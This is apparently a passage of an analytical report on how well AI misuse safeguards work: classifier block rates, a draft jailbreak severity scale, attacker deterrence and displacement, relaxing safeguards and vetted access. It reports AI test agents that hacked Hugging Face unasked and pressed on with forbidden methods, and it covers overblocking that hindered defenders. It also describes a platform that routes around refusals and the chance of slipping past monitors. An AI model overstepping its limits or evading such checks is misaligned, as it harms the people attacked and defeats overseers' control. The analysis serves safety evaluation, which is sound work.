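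The share of attempts that get through depends on which methods people use. Suppose that after the fix, 80% of attempts still use the old technique, which the classifier blocks 99% of the time, and 20% use a different one that it blocks half the time. Then 10.8% of all attempts get through, nearly 11 times the rate for the old technique alone. Attackers who know about the fix have little reason to keep using the old technique, so the 99% figure will probably apply to a smaller share of attempts over time.

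A classifier can block a technique 99% of the time and still prevent much less than 99% of the harm. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help. On Anthropic's account, then, the classifier prevents almost no harm. If the government was right about Mythos-level capabilities, the classifier prevents far more harm, but any variation that gets past it is also far more dangerous.

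Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging as a result of the fix, but gives no figure for the increase. It promised to keep refining the classifier to reduce these errors.

Anthropic adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is broader support than the 99% figure, and it comes from within the department that imposed the controls. But it is Anthropic's summary of the centre's view, and it includes no success rates or hours of effort. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* came out while Fable 5 was offline, so it could not have tested the new classifier and can't supply the missing figures for it.

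### Scoring a bypass by whom it helps

Anthropic said that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, and after the redeployment Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

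| Axis | What raises the score | Attackers it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Hacking experts, or only novices |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack | People with many different goals, or only one |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill | Anyone, or only people skilled at using language models |
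| Discoverability | The technique is easier to find or already public | The general public, or only specialists |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. One technique might produce output that would impress a professional hacker but take great skill with language models to use. Another might work on the first try for anybody but produce output that helps only beginners. These techniques would help quite different groups of attackers, but a single attack success rate can't distinguish between them.

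The draft adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the technique is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. Jailbreaking a present-day model to find the same flaw would score lower, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

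A safeguard's benefit can also shrink as public tools improve, because in the uplift model better tools raise the chance of success without the assistant. A classifier could keep blocking 99% of requests for help with a particular task for years while the harm it prevented fell to zero. To keep its estimate of the benefit current, a developer therefore has to track what attackers can do without its model as well as how they attack the model.

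The disagreement over Fable 5 would depend mostly on the capability score. If Anthropic is right, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new and would be rated CJS-0, even though Moussouris found it easy. If the bypass unlocked Mythos-level abilities, its capability score would be high, and its ease of use would raise the level further. Using the scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have focused it on a question both sides could test by giving the same tasks to other models.

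Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to other available models can leave companies with no reason to fix a weakness they share. If three companies' models can all help with the same attack, each company can correctly report that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, but attackers would lose that help only if all three fixed their models. Anthropic's comparison fairly answers the claim that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show how much harm all of those models make possible together.

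The capability score also gives more weight to help for experts than to help for novices, who may be far more numerous. Suppose one jailbreak raises the success rate of 100 experts by 5 percentage points, and another raises that of 10,000 novices by 0.1 points. The first adds 5 expected successes and the second adds 10. Experts may do more damage per success, which could justify the weighting, but the draft doesn't account for how many people of each kind are trying. A developer would have to combine the severity level with an estimate of those numbers to work out the expected harm.

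## How safeguards change who attempts misuse

A safeguard can change how many people attempt misuse and who they are. Some people give up when they learn that a system blocks dangerous requests, and others take their requests to another company. A red team can't measure either response, because the developer pays its members to keep attacking one system.

### Outside causes and responses

Some changes in who attempts misuse would happen whatever the developer did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes individuals running hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, because AI agents now do much of the work. Anyone can download software for directing such agents. A developer that tightened its safeguards in those months and then saw more sophisticated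 attacks might wrongly conclude that only experts were left, when novices had acquired better tools.

Publicity can also draw people into attempting misuse. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) cites an earlier finding that each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. In the paper's own data, hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of attempts when successes and failures were counted together. A widely reported jailbreak might attract people in the same way.

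Other changes are responses to the safeguard. Deterrence means people don't try because they expect to fail or be caught. Displacement means they switch to something else, such as another company's model. If novices leave more readily than experts, the people who remain are more skilled on average, which is called selection.

These responses can make a safeguard look worse or better than it is. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a system, 950 of them are novices, and the success rates are the ones from the earlier invented example. Without a safeguard, 115 would succeed. The table shows what happens with the safeguard, depending on what 760 of the novices do.

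| What the 760 novices do | Attempts on this system | Successes on this system | Success rate on this system | Successes on all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying | 1,000 | 24.5 | 2.45% | 24.5 |
| Give up | 240 | 16.9 | 7.0% | 16.9 |
| Move to a system where 5% of them succeed | 240 | 16.9 | 7.0% | 54.9 |

When the novices give up, the success rate per attempt nearly triples even though fewer people succeed. A developer that watched only this rate would think its safeguard had got worse. When the novices move elsewhere, the developer sees the same figures as when they give up, but more than twice as many people succeed as when everyone stayed. The safeguard then prevents about half of the original 115 successes, compared with 85% if the novices give up.

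### Estimates that fail when people respond

Economists have a well-known version of this problem. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past behaviour can't reliably predict the effect of a new policy, because that behaviour depended on the old policy. For example, how much firms invest in response to a tax credit depends on whether they expect it to last. An estimate from years when credits were temporary may be badly wrong for a permanent credit.

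Clymer and colleagues' uplift model is open to the same criticism, because it assumes that the number of attempts and people's persistence stay the same however strong the safeguards are. If safeguards deter people, the estimated risk is too high, which is the safer error. But if people switch to another company's system instead, the model's estimate of prevented harm can include harm that has only moved there.

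Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment of predictions that alter what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an organisation deploys a model with settings θ. The model's expected loss, or average error, is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because they determine both how the model treats each case z and which cases it receives. For a misuse classifier, θ determines what gets blocked and also affects who keeps trying. A red-team test measures what gets blocked while holding fixed the set of people attempting misuse.

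A developer might respond by retraining its classifier on whatever traffic the last version received. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a classifier that further retraining would not change, if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the classifier's parameters cause only small enough changes in the data. A different classifier might still do better once people had responded to it. The condition on small changes could also fail for misuse, since a minor patch might change the traffic a lot by sending everyone to a newly published jailbreak.

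### Metal detectors in airports

Airport security provides decades of data on how attackers respond to a safeguard. US airports introduced metal detectors and stricter checkpoints in early 1973, and 11 hijackings occurred from 1973 to 1976. According to Dugan and colleagues, the economist William Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more in that period without mandatory screening and with the chance of catching hijackers still at its 1972 level, which implies a reduction of about 79% to 86%.

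Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, also reports that the authorities caught every hijacker in those four years. A study of only the people caught would cover 11 attempts and miss the dozens that he estimates the measures prevented. It is harder to tell how many of those were prevented by deterrence, because the aviation authority's data, which Dugan and colleagues used, exclude anyone caught before passing the security gate. A fall in recorded hijackings therefore reflects both people whom the detectors stopped and people who never tried.

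In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for displacement in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model in which each type of attack could affect the others over time, and tested whether attacks changed when a new policy began. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. They also found that fortifying embassies reduced hostage sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

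CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database, summarises a 2006 review that combined five studies of airport security. On average, security measures led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant. The measures may still have been useful, because a hijacking can endanger far more people than a kidnapping, and counting attacks ignores that difference. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Public Safety Canada notes that the review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

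There is some evidence of selection too. Dugan and colleagues' estimates imply that the 1973 measures cut the rate of non-terrorist hijackings by 63% and of terrorist hijackings by 47%. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and they concluded that the policies they studied had not affected terrorists. But the data included only 123 terrorist hijackings, compared with 700 others, and the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it would raise terrorists' share of hijackings only modestly, for example from 15% to about 20%.

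Later research challenges the idea that attackers always find a substitute. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the metal detectors were introduced. They found a mix of displacement to other attacks and declines in attacks that the detectors were not meant to prevent. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had shifted attacks to American targets abroad, and their results did not support this.

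The amount of displacement probably depends on how good the alternatives are and how hard it is to switch. A group that has planned a hijacking needs new plans, and perhaps new people, to carry out a kidnapping instead, but someone refused by one chatbot can ask another the same question within a minute. Displacement could therefore be a bigger problem for AI safeguards than it was for airport security, at least while some capable models have weak safeguards.

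### What usage logs hide

AI developers can look for these responses in their usage logs, but only among the attempts that someone detects. A developer that detects 80 attempts in a month may have caught 80% of 100 attempts or 40% of 200.

Trends in detected attempts are just as ambiguous. Suppose the developer strengthens its safeguards and the number of attempts it detects falls from 80 to 60 the next month. If it still detects 80% of attempts, total attempts have fallen from 100 to 75, perhaps because of deterrence. If people have learned to hide better and it now detects only 40%, total attempts have risen to 150.

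A second, independent way of detecting attempts would help estimate how many there are. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose investigators find 50 attempts without using the automatic flags, and 40 of them are among the 80 already flagged. That suggests the flags catch 80% of attempts and that there were about 100 in total. If only 20 of the 50 had been flagged, the estimated total would be 200. This estimate will be too low if people who are good at hiding from the classifier are also good at hiding from investigators, which seems likely. Neither method can count people who were deterred, because they made no attempt.

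Even counting the people who did try is difficult, because accounts don't match people one to one. Anthropic found one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one Iranian actor that spread its work across accounts in 16 organisations. Criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests would have appeared under the victim's name. Some users reached Claude through services that kept no record of what they wrote.

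The detection rate can also vary with how people ask. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian actor's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the actor made the purpose less obvious.

### Who was caught

The people in Anthropic's report are very different from the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who have little experience or money. Anthropic's report covers suspected state-backed hackers, organised criminals, spyware vendors and engineers working on missiles and drones. Those working on weapons mostly already had expertise in the hardware and used Claude to write software for it.

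The five biology cases all involve working scientists. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and others worked on toxins or on how viruses evade the immune system. Such research can lead to vaccines and medicines, or to more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company could not determine their intentions. Counting these cases as five attempts to make a biological weapon would therefore be wrong.

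They do show that a safeguard built for novices may do little about specialists, even if it stops 99% of novices. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's biology classifier did little to impede the work. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and the scientists were studying new compounds. In another case, a customer of the reseller used Opus 5, one of Anthropic's newer models, to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour, and the classifier did not block it.

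However, the report can't show what share of the people attempting misuse are specialists. Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases and says they are not typical. Novices might be missing because few attempt misuse, because the safeguards deterred them, or because their attempts were too crude to be worth describing.

How Anthropic found people also affects who appears in its findings. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule and might never have been noticed. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without a similar review of other users, we cannot tell whether worrying research is more common in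 those institutions.

Reports from other companies would help to estimate how many novices or trained biologists seek dangerous help, but Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons. It mentions that OpenAI and Google have drawn attention to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another company's answers, but that is a different kind of abuse and doesn't help with this estimate.

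A safety case can still be correct about novices, but a developer that wants to claim its total biological risk is low also needs to estimate separately how much the model helps specialists and how often the safeguards stop them. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. This is reasonable given the toxin cases, in which a classifier could not have judged the user's intent from the text alone.

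### Where blocked users go

One of the biology cases is direct evidence of displacement. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists from countries where Claude is not available. Its developer had noticed that the classifiers were frustrating these customers and built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

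Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology requests to more permissive models, and its developer added a test to check that requests Claude normally rejects did not reach Claude. Blocking did not end this platform's activity, although WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Anthropic as saying that it blocked each of the malicious activities it identified.

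Displacement doesn't always cancel a safeguard's benefit. The bird flu researcher ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but its estimate fits what is known about these older models' abilities.

The benefit of blocking someone therefore depends on the next-best model they can use. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with the blocked model. If the user gives up on AI, blocking lowers the chance by 8 percentage points. If they switch to a model that gives them an 8% chance, blocking lowers the chance by only 2 points.

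Open-weight models are an especially difficult alternative to police, because anyone can download them and run them privately, where no company can close an account. Several people in Anthropic's report ran models on their own machines. A contractor in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the contractor's account stopped the design work but not the system. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. But Anthropic doesn't report that being blocked led either of them to do this, and they may have wanted privacy or lower costs, so the report doesn't establish that safeguards cause misusers to switch to their own models.

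Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could improve the alternatives to safeguarded models. Anthropic says it disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities, and warns that a model trained this way does not inherit Claude's safeguards. If the copies are good enough, people whom Claude refuses will give up less capability by switching to them.

### When the attempter is a program

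AI agents can also attempt misuse. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No user had asked them to. According to OpenAI, the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and a research model used only internally was mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) states that, based on retrospective testing, the company believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. OpenAI is inferring from the safeguards' performance in later tests what they would have done against those agents in July. The post gives no methods or figures to support this inference.

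OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released a few days earlier, describes the tests but makes a weaker claim, that the production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI reports three results:

- Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in the hacking evaluation.
- When it gave models the instructions and software that customers use, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the previous level.
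- A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined.

OpenAI describes the last two as preliminary, and doesn't report how many runs or records it used.

The classifier result is believable, but it comes from agents that OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks, which its production classifiers are designed to block. With the classifiers on, many of the tasks would never have started, and neither would the attack. The result is therefore little evidence about an agent that gets a harmless task and turns to hacking along the way. The technical report describes such a case from training, in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software exploited a security flaw to copy the original.

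The review result comes from replaying records of what the agents did without a reviewer. This shows which recorded actions the reviewer would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done next. OpenAI found that these agents rarely gave up and used more forbidden methods the longer they worked. If a reviewer missed 5% of dangerous actions, an agent that tried 20 independent ones would get at least one past it 64% of the time.

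A flagged action can also still go ahead, because the reviewer can ask the user to confirm it instead of blocking it, and the user might approve it by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Those signs arose in research, where the production safeguards were not running, but they show that warnings only help if someone acts on them.

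The result for the customer instructions and software is stronger evidence because it measures how models behave with a safeguard in place. But even a small rate can matter when there are many agents. In a later OpenAI test with difficult hacking tasks and decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs without production safeguards. One per cent of that rate is 0.56%, or about six attempts in 1,000 runs. Other safeguards might stop all six, but agents that share discoveries, as these did, need only one attempt to succeed.

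Together, the tests make it likely that production safeguards would have stopped many of the agents' recorded actions, and perhaps the whole incident. To show that the safeguards would have prevented the incident, OpenAI would need to rerun the evaluation many times in a sealed environment with them on, and let the agents respond when blocked.

The result would also need checking for each new model, because the model is the one attempting the misuse. OpenAI reports that its next model, Astra, never went after the decoys in the same test. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, and the test covers one kind of temptation, which the company already knew about.

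## What relaxing a safeguard does to the estimate

Developers often relax a safeguard after a release so that it blocks less, either for every user or for a chosen group. Before doing so, they look at how much misuse has succeeded so far. If few attempts have succeeded under a strict safeguard, it may be because few people want to misuse the system, or because many do and the safeguard stops or deters them. Relaxing the safeguard would add little harm in the first case and a lot in the second, but the usage logs could look the same in both.

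Apart from one case of distillation, the misuse that Anthropic described in its September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos. This doesn't show that misusers have little interest in the stronger models, because the report covered nine months and Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of them. Fable 5's safeguards also passed flagged requests to an Opus model, so many people who tried to misuse Fable would have ended up using Opus.

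### Attempts and success rates

Suppose people make N₀ misuse attempts in a year before a relaxation, and a share p₀ of them succeed. Afterwards they make N₁ attempts, and a share p₁ succeed. The change in the number of successes is

ΔH = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + p₁(N₁ − N₀)

N₀(p₁ − p₀) is the number of successes gained because the existing attempts work more often, and p₁(N₁ − N₀) is the number that come from additional attempts. If the average damage per success stays the same, multiplying it by ΔH gives the added harm.

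Say there were 1,000 attempts and the relaxation doubles the success rate from 2% to 4%.

| Attempts after the relaxation | Added by existing attempts | Added by new attempts | Total added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If attempts triple from 1,000 to 3,000, relaxing the safeguard adds 100 successes, five times the 20 it would add with attempts fixed. How to divide the 100 between the higher success rate and the extra attempts is partly a matter of convention, because the 2,000 new attempts would have produced 40 successes even at the old rate.

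A red team can estimate p₁ before the change by attacking the relaxed version. It can't estimate N₁, because that depends on people who have not yet tried because the old safeguard deterred them. A developer can still work out how large an increase in attempts it could tolerate. If it would accept at most 50 more successes in this example, N₁ can be at most 1,750, a 75% rise in attempts. It then has to judge whether a larger rise is plausible.

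The formula applies the same success rate to new and existing attempts, but the two rates may differ. If the newcomers are mostly novices who succeed 1% of the time, their 2,000 attempts add 20 successes instead of 80. If they are skilled people who had been waiting for a less restricted model and succeed 10% of the time, their attempts add 200.

Some newcomers may also have been using another company's model. If 3.5% of their attempts succeeded there, the 2,000 attempts would have produced 70 successes anyway, and moving those attempts to the relaxed system adds only 10. Successes across all systems then rise by 30, but a developer that counted only successes on its own system would report an increase of 100.

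### Relaxing for everyone or for a vetted group

Making a safeguard block less for all users can change both the number of attempts and the success rate among all attempters. If blocks are lifted only for vetted users, the success rate stays the same for everyone else, and the added harm comes from attempters who gain vetted access by deceiving the vetters, stealing an account or already working for an approved organisation. Their success rate can rise much more than it would if the safeguard blocked less for everyone, because most of the safeguard no longer applies to them.

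Suppose each of the 1,000 attempts comes from a different person, and ten of those people get vetted access that raises their chance of success from 2% to 40%. That adds 3.8 successes, compared with 20 from doubling everyone's success rate. But if 53 or more of them got vetted access, it would add more harm than relaxing the safeguard for everyone. The programme might also attract people who would not have tried the restricted version, and the developer should count them too.

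In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes setting a risk level for each tool, giving access in tiers and verifying that users of the riskier tools are legitimate. It favours access through a developer-controlled interface, which can reach many users while keeping some oversight. NTI acknowledges that developers still need to develop these elements further. One missing element is an error rate for the vetting, without which nobody can tell whether a programme wrongly admits closer to ten people or 53.

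### Fable 5's biology update

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Anthropic said at launch that the model's safeguards as a whole triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions from people who never ask about biology.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Most questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology now reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus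 5.

The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so the change in total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology accounted for 60% of fallbacks in a chat app and 5% in a coding tool, the total would fall by 51% in the app but only about 4% in the coding tool.

Anthropic later described the same update a little differently in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, stating that the classifiers fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If both figures are right, either those requests made up nearly all of the biology fallbacks, or fallbacks on other biology requests also fell by about 85%. The second would be a much larger relaxation, but the first seems more likely because Anthropic still sends research questions to its Opus models.

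Anthropic published much less about attackers than about ordinary users. It says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The announcement gives no attack success rate, number of test attacks or hours of red-teaming, so "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests the updated classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 biology fallbacks a week, including 99 of the 100 harmful requests people sent. The updated classifier causes 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether the 15,000 include 99 of the 100 or only 50, but in the second case the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 1 to 50.

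The requests that the old classifier blocked only as a precaution are some cause for concern. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a wide safety margin catches some of these disguised tasks. Its assessments also found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not get elsewhere.

Anthropic's update probably added little harm. A better-trained classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, and most of what Anthropic unblocked is in textbooks and on health websites. This conclusion rests mainly on the kind of content involved, because Anthropic has published almost no evidence about how often attackers get past the new classifier.

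### Changing the rules along with the classifier

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and said its cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Fable 5.1 still blocks people from writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, and from searching for vulnerabilities in compiled software, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers.

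A change in the rules makes the percentage hard to interpret. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 requests, of which 50 were searches for vulnerabilities in source code, 40 were harmless coding tasks that it blocked by mistake, and 10 were attacks. The new rules allow the 50 searches even if the classifier is no more accurate. If the classifier also stops making 10 of its 40 mistakes, total blocks fall from 100 to 40, and the rule change accounts for five-sixths of that reduction.

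The reduction in false positives depends on which rules define them. Under the old rules, they fall from 40 to 30, or by 25%. Under the new rules, the 50 searches also count as past false positives, so the total falls from 90 to 30, or by 67%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of its 60% figure comes from the rule change. It also expects about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, but interventions include correct blocks, so that figure isn't a false-positive rate.

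The same problem affects attack success rates. A test counts an attack as successful if the attacker gets forbidden help, so help that the developer later permits no longer counts. The measured rate can then stay the same while attackers get more from the model. In one outside test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got the model to identify known vulnerabilities in files of code, but did not get a working exploit. Anthropic did not treat identifying the vulnerabilities as a failure, because the new rules allow it.

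For requests that remain forbidden, Anthropic published far more about attackers than it had in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes four main tests:

- An automated attacker with up to 400 calls to the model tried to complete concrete tasks, such as stealing data in a sealed environment, and learned whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5.1 was "comparably robust" to Fable 5.
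- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's attacker also asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

Two of the outside groups reused their tasks from earlier models, which makes comparison easier. Together the tests suggest that the success rate on forbidden tasks did not rise much for attackers like these testers. But 74 hours of testing is short compared with the thousands of hours before Fable 5's release, and researchers at Amazon still found a bypass within days of that release.

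Four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. That is plausible, but it is not a measured result. Testers could check it by giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own.

There is better evidence that allowing vulnerability searches added little. Opus 5, which was already public, lets any user run them. Anthropic compared it with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for vetted users. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a basic flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The gap was much larger when the models had to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, where Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic allowed vulnerability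 searches, in which its new model had no clear advantage over the public one, and kept blocking exploit writing, in which the new model was clearly better.

Anthropic uses the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, but the new model is more capable. If someone who gets past a safeguard receives better help than before, p can rise even though the developer hasn't relaxed any safeguards.

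### What overblocking costs

Blocking too much causes its own problems, including for safety. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models refused and that Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. The safeguards hindered the victim while it was still dealing with the attack.

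A classifier that blocks work on pathogens and toxins will also block some work on vaccines and medicines. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

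Independent benchmarks show that blocking can substantially reduce a model's usefulness in an affected field. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, second among the models tested. When the testers counted its refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th.

The safeguards reduced performance less in a broader test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8, for an overall pass rate of 22.0%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

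Customers may also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that safeguards stopped some users' sessions partway through a task. If legitimate users move to systems with weaker safeguards, the safer developer loses revenue to the developers of those systems.

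Fewer false alarms also make it easier to find real misuse. In the earlier example, only about 9% of a classifier's flags were correct. Cutting the false flags by 85% would raise that share to about 40% if the classifier still caught the same 99 malicious requests, and to about 38% if it caught only 90. Investigators could then examine each flag more carefully and perhaps stop attempts they would otherwise have missed.

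Whether these gains justify relaxing a safeguard depends on how much damage each additional success would do. A developer could reasonably accept 20 more cases of someone getting help with a nuisance website attack in return for making security work much easier, but not 20 more successful attempts to build a biological weapon. This is why Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at first and then narrow the block was defensible, even though it frustrated many users. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

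### Vetted access to hacking tools

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers access to models with fewer restrictions. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 10 August 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to perform advanced security tasks and refuse fewer requests.

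OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests from an internal set of advanced hacking tasks. The ordinary version of Sol completed 1.5% and the Blue version 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the cybersecurity model it replaced.

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these tasks because the model's own training led it to refuse nearly all of them. Blue may make a bigger difference for less advanced requests, which this test did not cover. Red makes a very large difference, and how much harm it adds depends on how well OpenAI keeps out people attempting misuse.

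Suppose 1,000 people with harmful aims each send one request like those in the test. The ordinary model would complete about 15 of them. If 16 of these people got Red access, the total would be about 30. Wrongly admitting 1.6% of these people would therefore double the number of harmful requests that OpenAI's models completed. A completed request does not guarantee a successful attack, and people who have given OpenAI their identity may be less willing to risk an attack. OpenAI has not published how often its vetting goes wrong.

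Besides vetting, the programme includes identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. From 1 September, three weeks after announcing the new tiers, OpenAI also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. It was still working on better monitoring when it announced the tiers.

Access can also extend beyond the people a developer vets. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco can build Daybreak's models into their own products and use them in work for customers. An estimate of harm would have to include those customers to the extent they can direct the model. OpenAI's life-science programme approves institutions, and a large university or company may have thousands of people.

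Anthropic limits vetted users' access by field. Its programme for life scientists lifts the biology restrictions on Mythos 5.1 but keeps the other safeguards in place. If someone with harmful aims gets through the vetting, their chance of success rises for biological misuse but should barely change for hacking. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

### What vetted testers can show

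OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in stages. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cyber capability, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. Forlini reports that OpenAI would first give full access to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It would watch how the model performed and expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

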